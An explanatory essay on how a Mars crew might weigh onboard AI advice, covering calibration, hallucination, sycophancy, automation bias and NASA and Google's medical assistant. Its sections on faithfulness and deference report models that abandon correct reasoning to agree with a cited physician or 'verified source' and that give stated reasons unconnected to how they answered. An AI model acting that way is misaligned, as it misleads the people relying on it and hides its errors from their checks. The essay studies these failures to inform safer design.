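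Weaker models can be extremely overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes models that answered 16% to 29% of a hard test correctly, with average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model in each family was better calibrated. These findings matter for spacecraft, which may not have enough computing power for the largest models. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so engineers would need to test the exact model they intended to fly.

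A model may also contain better information about its own accuracy than it gives the user. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal that tracked models' accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Engineers could try this on a ship's AI if they had access to its internal workings.

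A simpler remedy is to use ground tests to correct the AI's confidence figure. If a frozen model assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 simulated life-support diagnoses and 140 are right, the display could show 70% in place of 90%. The correction would hold only for faults similar to those in the tests.

People seem to trust a machine more when it can judge its own limits. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compares two image classifiers, one of which had learned to assess its own competence. The researchers expected people to trust that one more even when both were equally accurate, and the title indicates that they did. The extra trust would be justified if people could use the self-assessment to decide when to take over.

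### Invented facts

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated text-predicting model must give some probability to false facts. An onboard assistant therefore needs a rule for what to do when its confidence is low, such as looking up the answer or telling the crew that it doesn't know.

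No single error rate would apply to every spacecraft assistant, because models make up facts more often on some questions than on others, and some models can look up the answer. ConfidenceBench includes an especially difficult kind of question, such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book is. Reasoning can't supply the answer, and the wrong options look just as plausible as the right one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions. A crew member would be asking a similar question if they wanted to know how tightly to fasten a particular bolt.

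Even if an assistant invented a fact in only one answer out of 200, a crew that asked it 20 questions a day would receive about 27 invented facts during a nine-month transit.

A badly framed question can lead an AI to give a false answer. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that language models produced false medical information in response to illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the problem. Similarly, an astronaut who asks how to reset a valve that the ship doesn't have might get fluent instructions instead of being told that there is no such valve.

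Designers can reduce the risk by having the assistant retrieve facts from the ship's manuals, much as Daphne-AT draws on its knowledge graph. The assistant should show the original passage beside its answer, so the crew can check whether the manual supports the answer.

### Do the written reasons explain the answer?

Language models can write out their reasoning, but what they write may not describe how they reached the answer. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it convinces the reader, and its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

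*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarizes evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from the process that produced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalized their answers to realistic prompts with no planted cues, at rates that varied widely between models.

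In one example from *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B, a small model, what a urine test would show for a man with diabetes who had gone three days without insulin. The model reasoned correctly that his bicarbonate would be low and chose the matching answer. When the researchers added a hint that a board-certified physician favoured a different answer, the model wrote the same correct reasoning but chose the physician's answer, which listed bicarbonate as high. A reader who checked only the medical reasoning would have missed the error, which was in the last step.

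Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by deleting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been unnecessary, or the remaining text may have contained the same information. *A rubric landscape* notes that deleting one step at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict how it will behave. More reasoning effort helped slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

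Such predictions would be useful on a ship. If the assistant says it suspected the scrubber because humidity was high, its diagnosis should change when the humidity reading is normal. Engineers could test this by changing the reading in a simulation with an identical copy of the model. If the diagnosis stays the same, humidity probably wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

### When a senior person disagrees

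Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with people even when those people are wrong. In a study by Joswin and colleagues, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician reduced the accuracy of three small models to 15%, 29% and 34%, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models and found that they generally gave more weight to endorsements from people of higher rank. One small DeepSeek model answered 54% of medical exam questions correctly on its own. It got 92% right when a physician endorsed the correct answer and 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. It also became more confident when the physician misled it.

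Deferring to an expert can improve a model's accuracy, but it makes the model much less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a commander diagnoses 80% of faults correctly and tells the AI her view first. If the AI responded as the DeepSeek model did, it would be right about 78% of the time:

0.8 × 92.4% + 0.2 × 18.7% ≈ 78%

That is far better than the model's 54% on its own, but slightly worse than the commander's record. The AI would usually agree with her, and she might mistake its agreement for independent support.

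Deference to documents could be a bigger problem. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions. When a note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source", seven of the models changed 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. A user who claimed to be an expert usually had less effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

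A ship's AI could make the same kind of mistake if its software labelled readings from a faulty sensor as verified, or if it retrieved an outdated procedure. Training a model to stand up to users may not prevent this. In three families of open models, Kumar and Chopra reduced agreement with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points by removing an internal signal linked to sources. Removing the signal linked to users had much less effect. Engineers would need to test separately for agreement with wrong users and agreement with wrong sources.

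The way a crew consults its AI also affects its answers. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that models deferred to authority more often when several authorities agreed, and also when the authority's claim came after the question instead of before it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduces sycophancy, especially when the model's first answer was right, but can also hide the sycophancy that remains.

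A crew should ask for the AI's diagnosis before offering its own, and the software should record that first answer. If the AI later changes its diagnosis, it should name the new evidence, such as the discovery that a filter is clean. It should not change its diagnosis just because the commander repeats that she disagrees.

### What does admitting a mistake do to later trust?

A good explanation can restore trust after an AI makes a visible error. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of advice from a simulated financial adviser. Trust fell substantially after a single error. When the adviser explained the error, trust recovered, in some cases to above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

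This is encouraging for designers, but trust that ends up higher after an error isn't necessarily calibrated. A frozen model will have the same weakness the next day, however well it explains what happened. An explanation justifies more trust if it shows that someone has fixed the cause, or if it helps people recognize the error next time.

An AI's admission of a mistake is useful to a crew if it identifies the error, lists other advice the error may have affected, and describes how to catch it in future. For example, the AI might report that sensor 1 has been reading too high since Monday, that two other recommendations relied on it, and that the crew should check it against the handheld monitor from now on.

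The assistant should also report errors that did no harm or that nobody noticed. These reports will probably lower the crew's trust for a while, and they should, because the crew has learned something about the system's limits. Designers who judged an assistant by how much the crew trusts it would have an incentive to leave such reports out.

### Two messages about the same fault

Suppose the carbon dioxide reading is climbing on a ship near Mars. All the figures in this example are invented. One assistant might send this message:

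> The carbon dioxide removal assembly has a stuck valve. A full analysis of the ship's data found a close match to this fault, and confidence is very high. Replace the valve now to protect the crew.

Another might send this:

> Sensor 1 shows carbon dioxide rising from 3.0 to 3.9 mmHg in three hours. The likely causes are a stuck valve in the removal assembly (70%), a faulty sensor (25%) or something else that is raising the level (5%). In ground tests, diagnoses with about 70% confidence were right 66 times out of 100. You can check sensor 1 by holding the portable monitor next to it. A reading near 3.9 means the rise is real, while a reading near 3.0 points to a faulty sensor and gives no reason to touch the valve. At this rate the cabin will reach the 6.0 mmHg limit in about seven hours, which leaves time to check and to ask Earth. No sensor shows the valve's position, so this diagnosis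 does not take it into account.

The first message gives a reason, but the crew can't check it because they don't know which data the assistant analysed, what else could produce the same pattern, or what would show that the diagnosis was wrong.

The second message favours the same diagnosis but gives the crew a quick way to overturn it. Suppose the portable monitor correctly shows whether the rise is real 95% of the time. If it reads 3.0, the probability that the sensor is at fault goes from 25% to 86%:

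(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

The crew would have avoided taking apart a valve that was probably working. This check would be useful even if the written reasons did not accurately describe how the model reached its diagnosis, because the monitor's air readings do not depend on the model.

An experiment by Daphne-AT's developers gives some support for the fuller message. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words or broad grades, with advanced ones that gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations particularly improved their performance in those cases. The advanced explanations always included both numbers and justifications, so the experiment can't show which helped.

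The second message could still mislead a crew. Precise percentages look authoritative even if nobody has tested them, and an assistant with the wrong diagnosis might propose a check that would give the same result whether or not the diagnosis was right. Before doing a check, the crew should ask what result would count against the diagnosis, and choose a different check if none would.

In a hull puncture, where the explanation can wait, the assistant should send only the pressure reading and the hatch to close.

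## How do crew members weigh advice against their own experience?

An experienced crew member may disagree with an AI's diagnosis even when the AI explains it well. For example, the AI might attribute a rising carbon dioxide reading to a stuck valve, while the flight engineer, who has repaired the unit before, suspects the sensor. Which one the crew should believe depends on how accurately each diagnoses this kind of fault, whether they relied on the same information, and how much time is left to check. Experts often misjudge these factors, sometimes clinging to their own view and sometimes giving it up too easily.

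### A simple model of disagreement

Assume that the fault has only two possible causes. The AI picks the right one with probability a, and the engineer does so with probability h. Assume too that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the engineer is. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the engineer wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). The AI is therefore right in this share of their disagreements:

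a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the engineer 80%, the AI is right in about 69% of their disagreements (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)). If the fault is unfamiliar and the AI's accuracy falls to 60% while the engineer's stays at 80%, that share falls to 27%.

| AI's accuracy (engineer's is 80%) | How often they disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
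|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 94% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 86% |

In this model, the crew should side with whichever is more accurate on that kind of fault, the AI or the engineer. The AI's overall accuracy can mislead them. An AI that is right on 95% of familiar faults and 60% of unfamiliar ones is right 90% of the time if six faults in seven are familiar. The crew should still prefer it to the engineer only on familiar faults, but an unfamiliar fault can look like a familiar one.

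If the crew always sided with the AI, they would be right 90% of the time, and the engineer's opinion would make no difference. Her opinion helps when the crew treat a disagreement between her and the AI as a reason to look for more evidence. If they made a perfect check every time the two disagreed, they would get 98% of diagnoses right, missing only the 2% that both the AI and the engineer got wrong.

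### When is a second measurement worth making?

Real checks take time and can give the wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the crew's best guess is right, q the probability that the check is right, and d the probability that waiting for the result leads to disaster, whatever the cause of the fault. A crew that acts at once succeeds with probability p. A crew that waits and acts on the result succeeds with probability q(1 − d), so the check is worth making if:

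q(1 − d) > p

If the AI and the engineer disagree and the AI has a 69% chance of being right, a check that is right 95% of the time is worth making unless the delay has more than about a 27% chance of causing disaster. Holding a portable monitor next to the carbon dioxide sensor takes a few minutes, so a crew with hours to spare should do it. If air is escaping through the hull, even a five-minute search might be too dangerous, and the crew should act on its best guess.

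When a crew member's experience and the advice agree, they have a 97% chance of being right. A further check isn't worth making then, even if it takes no time or effort, because if it contradicted them, they would still be more likely to be right than the check.

Checks also use up labour and supplies. If a wrong repair would waste ten hours of work, a check that raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 69% to 95% saves an average of 2.6 hours. That justifies a ten-minute reading but not a three-hour inspection.

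These calculations treat both mistakes as equally bad, but one is often worse. If an AI reports an ammonia leak and there is only a 27% chance that it's right, the crew should still isolate itself, as the station crew did in 2015. Ignoring a real leak could kill them, while they would lose some hours of work by responding to a false alarm.

### What if both learned from the same manuals?

The assumption that the engineer and the AI make independent errors fails if the AI uses the same manuals the engineer trained on. If a manual describes a fault wrongly, both are likely to make the same mistake.

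Suppose the AI is still wrong 10% of the time and the engineer 20%, but relying on the same sources raises the chance that both are wrong from 2% to 6%. They would then disagree on 18% of faults instead of 26%, and the AI would be right in 78% of those disagreements instead of 69%. But when they agreed, they would be wrong about 7% of the time instead of 3%. A crew that checks only when the two disagree would miss three times as many errors.

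When an engineer and an AI rely on the same sensor reading, the second opinion adds no evidence. Suppose each starts from even odds and then estimates an 80% chance that a valve is stuck. The combined probability would be 94% if they had used separate evidence, but still 80% if both had read only the same sensor.

People who count evidence twice because they and the AI both have it show what economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its consequences mathematically. When the person and the AI share little information, even a weak AI helps the person. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. In this model, a more capable AI doesn't solve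 the problem if it keeps drawing on the same sources, because the overlap stays about the same.

So an engineer adds most when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as how the pump sounds or whether the filter looks dirty.

### Experts who discount good advice

Radiologists provide some of the best evidence on how experts combine their own information with an AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average performance. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it.

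The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions but gave those predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, even though both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving good advice too little weight cannot by itself make someone's decisions worse than having no advice, but neglecting this overlap can. The AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the radiologists were unsure and worsened them when the radiologists were confident.

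In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received a plain recommendation instead of a probability, and they too held on to their first assessments, although the AI was often more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

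Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people. According to the review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), it is often stronger among experts in the subject, though people with more education tend to be more accepting of algorithms.

Crews can cause terrible harm when they override correct advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own judgement.

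Rejecting an AI's advice is not always a mistake. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs during ordinary hospital work. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot, but in only 84% when it reported one.

Good judgement would produce some of this difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite figures showing that such systems typically detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If one patient in ten had a clot, about 41% of such a system's positive reports and more than 98% of its negative ones would be right. A ship's AI will have the same problem with rare faults, so the crew needs to know how often each kind of warning is right.

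### Experts who accept bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its performance warrants, can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. However, following an AI that turns out to be wrong doesn't prove bias. In the model above, a crew with no time to check should follow the 90%-accurate AI, even though it will then repeat all the AI's mistakes.

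*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
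|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. They had some reason to trust the system after it had given ten correct answers.

Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical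 adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, they scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

Neither experiment shows exactly how much harm the bad advice did, because both compare people who received wrong advice with people who received right advice, not with people who received none. Part of the gap comes from losing useful help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The paper also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify, so a crew may be most likely to accept a diagnosis without question when checking it would take hours.

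Kahn and colleagues found less automation bias among future army officers than among members of the public of similar age and education. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, receive advice and decide whether to change their answers. In easier rounds where an AI gave wrong advice, an estimated 8% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18% of the public's, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

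Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may have helped, but they can't prove it. The public sample is also from 2022 and the cadet sample from 2025, when people had far more experience of AI errors.

The cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human adviser as for an AI. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested mattered more to them. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. In this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, although considering an adviser's testing is a sensible habit. A Mars crew could be misled in the same way by an impressive test record that didn't cover the fault they faced.

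Kahn and colleagues also report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms. This figure is probably misleading, because it is meant to cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer but seems to include nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. The cadets would have had about 524 of these easier rounds, and the analysis counts 516. If those rounds are included, a cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed would count as having rejected its advice.

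Reliable systems can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer, even if the crew catches a smaller share of its errors. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the crew catches a fifth of its errors, 0.8% of its diagnoses mislead them. If it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch three-fifths, 4% do.

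### After the AI makes a mistake

People may also abandon a good system after seeing it fail. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), citing work by Dietvorst and colleagues, attributes this to a desire for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites one pilot's prediction that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off.

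More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found some in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after an AI made errors, even though it was still performing as well as expected. However, only 17 of the 57 studies that measured trust looked at what people did.

People at work can overrule some of a system's decisions without switching it off. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied British railway signallers who supervise software that sets routes for trains. The signallers rarely turned the software off, but they often stepped in to force or prevent a particular decision. Their trust was related most strongly to how well they understood the software, not to its reliability. Reliability may have mattered less because the software had been in use for decades and was very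 reliable.

The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study overruled their AI less over time, rejecting 30% of the clots it reported in the first year and only 12% by the second. They may have learned that its reports were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Follow-up scans don't show which explanation is correct, because few patients were scanned again within 30 days and treatment may have cleared a clot in the meantime. Some radiologists still rejected half of the reported clots after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them, and experience didn't clearly explain the difference.

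One mistake should only slightly change a crew's estimate of the overall accuracy of an AI that has been tested many times. If the AI got 180 of 200 test diagnoses right, one more error lowers its record from 90% to 89.6%, so a crew member who is right 80% of the time should still usually prefer its answer to her own. But a frozen model may well repeat the mistake, so the crew should stop relying on it for that kind of fault until they understand what went wrong. The signallers' habit of overriding individual decisions is a better response than turning the whole system off.

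### Responsibility and command

A crew member's role may affect how willing she is to accept advice. Daniel Selva of the Daphne-AT project told This Week in Space that the pilots who were reluctant to use the assistant in HERA flew commercial aircraft. They felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to keep control. He thought at least one was also the mission's commander.

Selva was recalling only a couple of people, so he can't separate the effects of being a pilot, being in command and having a cautious personality. He described them as reticent about using the AI, which doesn't necessarily mean they decided more slowly or less well. They may have preferred the emergency chart.

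Responsibility can nevertheless distort a decision. A commander might expect three times as much blame for a disaster caused by following the AI as for one caused by trusting her own judgement. To minimize blame, she would follow the AI only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. At 69%, she would overrule it, although it was more than twice as likely to be right as she was. Mission managers could reduce this pressure by promising before launch to judge her on what she knew at the time, whether or not she followed the AI.

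People who must answer for a decision have good reason to want control over it, and designers may be able to give them that control without withholding the AI's help. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment in which 32 professional pilots decided where to divert a flight that couldn't reach its destination. The pilots were more willing to accept an AI that supported their thinking continuously than one that only recommended an airport, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of help. A ship's AI could help an engineer compare possible causes of a fault as evidence came in, instead of giving her a finished diagnosis to accept or reject.

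### What a long mission changes

Fatigue may make people more willing to take advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the distances between European cities, saw another person's estimate and revised their own. The researchers measured how far each student moved toward the advice. A student who guessed 1,000 km, saw an estimate of 1,400 km and settled on 1,100 km would have given the advice a weight of 25%.

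Students who had gone a night without sleep gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% for those who had slept. Most of the increase was for an adviser the researchers had ranked 52nd out of 100, whose advice rose in weight from 22% to 34%. The increase for an adviser ranked seventh was small enough to be due to chance. Tired students still gave more weight to the better adviser, but the difference was smaller.

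Taking more advice didn't hurt the students, because a compromise between two estimates is often closer to the truth than either one. But a crew deciding between a valve and a sensor can't compromise. The experiment also used human advisers, and it involved a single sleepless night, whereas astronauts are more likely to be slightly short of sleep for months.

Strong and colleagues consider it plausible that clinicians lose skill when they move from interpreting evidence to checking an AI's work, but they found few studies of this. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises a similar concern about trainees who use AI as a source of answers, but does not measure any loss of skill.

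In the model, a loss of skill could be dangerous and hard to notice. Suppose the engineer's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% during the voyage. On familiar faults, the crew can follow the AI, which is right 90% of the time, and do as well as ever. On unfamiliar faults, where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the crew could once rely on the engineer's 80% accuracy, but now she is no more accurate than the AI. She may also remember how good she used to be and remain just as confident. Strong and colleagues suggest having people reason through a case before they see the AI's answer, which would give the engineer regular practice and a record of her current accuracy.

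The crew will also lose quick access to an outside opinion. Mission control could still help with a slow fault, but not during a blackout or when the crew has only half an hour to respond. Other AI models might provide a partial substitute. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The other models came from different families, which probably made their errors less alike. On a ship, models that all relied on the same manuals and sensors would be less useful as a second opinion.

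Crewmates can provide second opinions too, but only if they form them separately. Suppose three crew members, each right 80% of the time, all disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time. If they reached their diagnoses independently, they have an 88% chance of being right. If two of them adopted the view of the third, a confident commander, the three opinions are no more reliable than hers alone, and the chance is 31%.

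A commander's confidence is useful only if it reflects how often she is right. In Agarwal's study, radiologists did worse with AI help when they were confident, so a confident person may still use advice badly. Before any discussion, each crew member should write down a diagnosis and how sure they are of it, and the commander should give hers last.

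## How can a crew rely on medical advice it cannot check?

A flight engineer can check an AI's diagnosis of a pump against years of work with similar equipment, but a crew medical officer, the astronaut who treats crewmates, may have much less experience by which to judge a medical diagnosis. On the International Space Station, the medical officer is often a pilot, engineer or scientist with a few dozen hours of medical training, enough to take vital signs, give injections, close a wound and follow emergency procedures. Flight surgeons, the doctors who look after astronauts from the ground, make most of the difficult decisions.

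A research scan happened to reveal a blood clot in a station astronaut's neck vein about two months into a mission. Specialists on Earth guided further ultrasound scans and chose the treatment. The station had only a small stock of injectable blood thinner, so the doctors lowered the dose to make the supply last until a cargo ship brought tablets about six weeks later.

Jacobs writes in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy* that station crews can reach a doctor almost instantly, get fresh medicine every few weeks, and return to Earth within hours if necessary. A crew on the way to Mars could do none of this. It could still ask Earth for a second opinion on many illnesses, because they develop over hours or days and a reply might arrive within an hour or two. But a doctor could not watch a scan live and tell the medical officer to tilt the probe. The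 crew would depend most on an AI in emergencies and during communication blackouts.

### NASA and Google's medical assistant

NASA and Google are developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes it as a proof of concept that could help a medical officer diagnose and treat symptoms when the crew is out of contact with doctors. Kelly is a vice president at Google Public Sector, which sells to governments.

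*Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) lists the data the developers want the assistant to use. This includes the usual medical data, such as vital signs, notes, laboratory results and ultrasound images, as well as data on cabin air, water quality, radiation, exercise and nutrition. Several AI programs share the work, in roles such as nurse, laboratory technician and imaging specialist. The assistant asks about symptoms, requests a physical examination, lists possible diagnoses and the tests that would help distinguish them, and proposes a plan of care.

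NASA's team graded the AI assistant by adapting a medical school examination in which a student sees a simulated patient while examiners mark a checklist. A volunteer played the medical officer. In Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System*, three physicians, one of them an astronaut, gave the assistant 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain (in the side between the ribs and the hip).

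Jacobs reports these figures as diagnostic accuracy, but they are almost certainly shares of the available marks. There was one case for each complaint, and an assistant can't be 74% right about a single diagnosis. In an earlier presentation by Nelson and colleagues, the checklist had six parts: introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. If those parts counted equally, an assistant that got no marks for treatment and full marks for everything else would score 83%. This matters because, according to the abstract of Nelson and colleagues' study, the assistant did worse on treatment than on diagnosis and sometimes had trouble with complex cases.

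Correlations between the graders' scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.9996, which Nelson and colleagues call strong agreement. If each correlation compares two graders' totals for the three cases, it is weak evidence of agreement. With only three pairs of numbers, two people scoring at random would reach 0.74 or higher about a quarter of the time. A high correlation also doesn't show that graders gave similar marks, because one grader could score every case 20 points lower than another and still correlate perfectly with them.

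The graded cases used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In the earlier round, its smallest version scored 78.5%, while a Google model more than three times as large scored 75%. That is mildly encouraging for a ship with limited computing power. However, Garcia and colleagues were switching to a model from the French company Mistral so that the assistant could run on a rugged portable computer, and that model could perform better or worse. Much more capable models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what developers could build today.

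The tests also graded only the assistant's advice. They did not measure what a crew most needs to know, which is whether the volunteer would have noticed bad advice and whether the volunteer performed better with the assistant than without it. When Daphne-AT's developers made that comparison in HERA, the benefit they had seen in the laboratory largely disappeared. The test cases also included an ankle injury and an earache, which are rarely fatal. Garcia and colleagues conclude that modest-sized models answer accurately "without hallucinations", but a handful of cases can't establish that for the hundreds of conditions a crew might face.

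Le (2026) reports in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* that the team has since connected a handheld ultrasound device to the system and used it for real-time diagnosis during a simulated mission. Le gives no figures for the accuracy of those diagnoses. NASA also plans to supply the assistant with UpToDate, a medical reference that many doctors use. This could help the medical officer considerably, because she could compare the assistant's advice with a passage written by physicians.

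### A robot to fetch the equipment

In October 2026 Google announced that it was working with NASA on a robot to accompany the assistant. Dille (2026), in *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*, calls the robot a proof of concept for medical needs and routine tasks. It would spend most of its time moving cargo, organizing tools and securing compartments, and would help the medical officer when someone was ill.

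Kelly told TechRadar for *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* that the robot succeeded 85% of the time at locating and moving a medical bag in early laboratory trials. The figure would be more informative with the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Longer tasks would also be harder. A robot that completes each of five steps 85% of the time, with independent failures, would finish all five only 44% of the time.

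The robot is to work only under the medical officer's supervision and make no decisions of its own, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua's report on Google's announcement. The developers want astronauts to be able to tell it to measure vital signs or do a simple ultrasound scan, but they have not yet shown an integrated robot that is ready for space.

An 85% success rate is less worrying for this job than it would be for a diagnosis. If the robot drops the bag or brings the wrong one, the medical officer can see the mistake at once and fetch the right one herself. She may not be able to tell that a diagnosis is wrong until the patient gets worse.

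### A suspected kidney stone

Anna Wojdecka, a design researcher at the Royal College of Art in London, has studied how trust might work between astronauts and a medical AI, which she calls an agent. Wojdecka and Platt, in *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams*, interviewed 25 experts in fields such as space medicine, engineering and astronaut training. They distinguish three directions of trust:

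- **Human trust in the agent** is a person's readiness to follow its advice, based on what they know of its performance and how supportively it behaves.
- **Agent trust in the human** is the system's assessment of whether a person can perform a task, given their condition, the circumstances and what it already knows about them.
- **Agent self-trust** is the system's confidence in its own data and model.

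The human's trust is an attitude, while the other two are software estimates that engineers could in principle compare with the facts.

A kidney stone shows where each one matters. Astronauts are prone to stones because their bones lose calcium in weightlessness and some of it ends up in their urine. Suppose an astronaut halfway to Mars wakes with waves of severe pain in his right side. The medical officer is a geologist. The assistant lists a kidney stone as the most likely cause and recommends fluids, a painkiller and an ultrasound scan.

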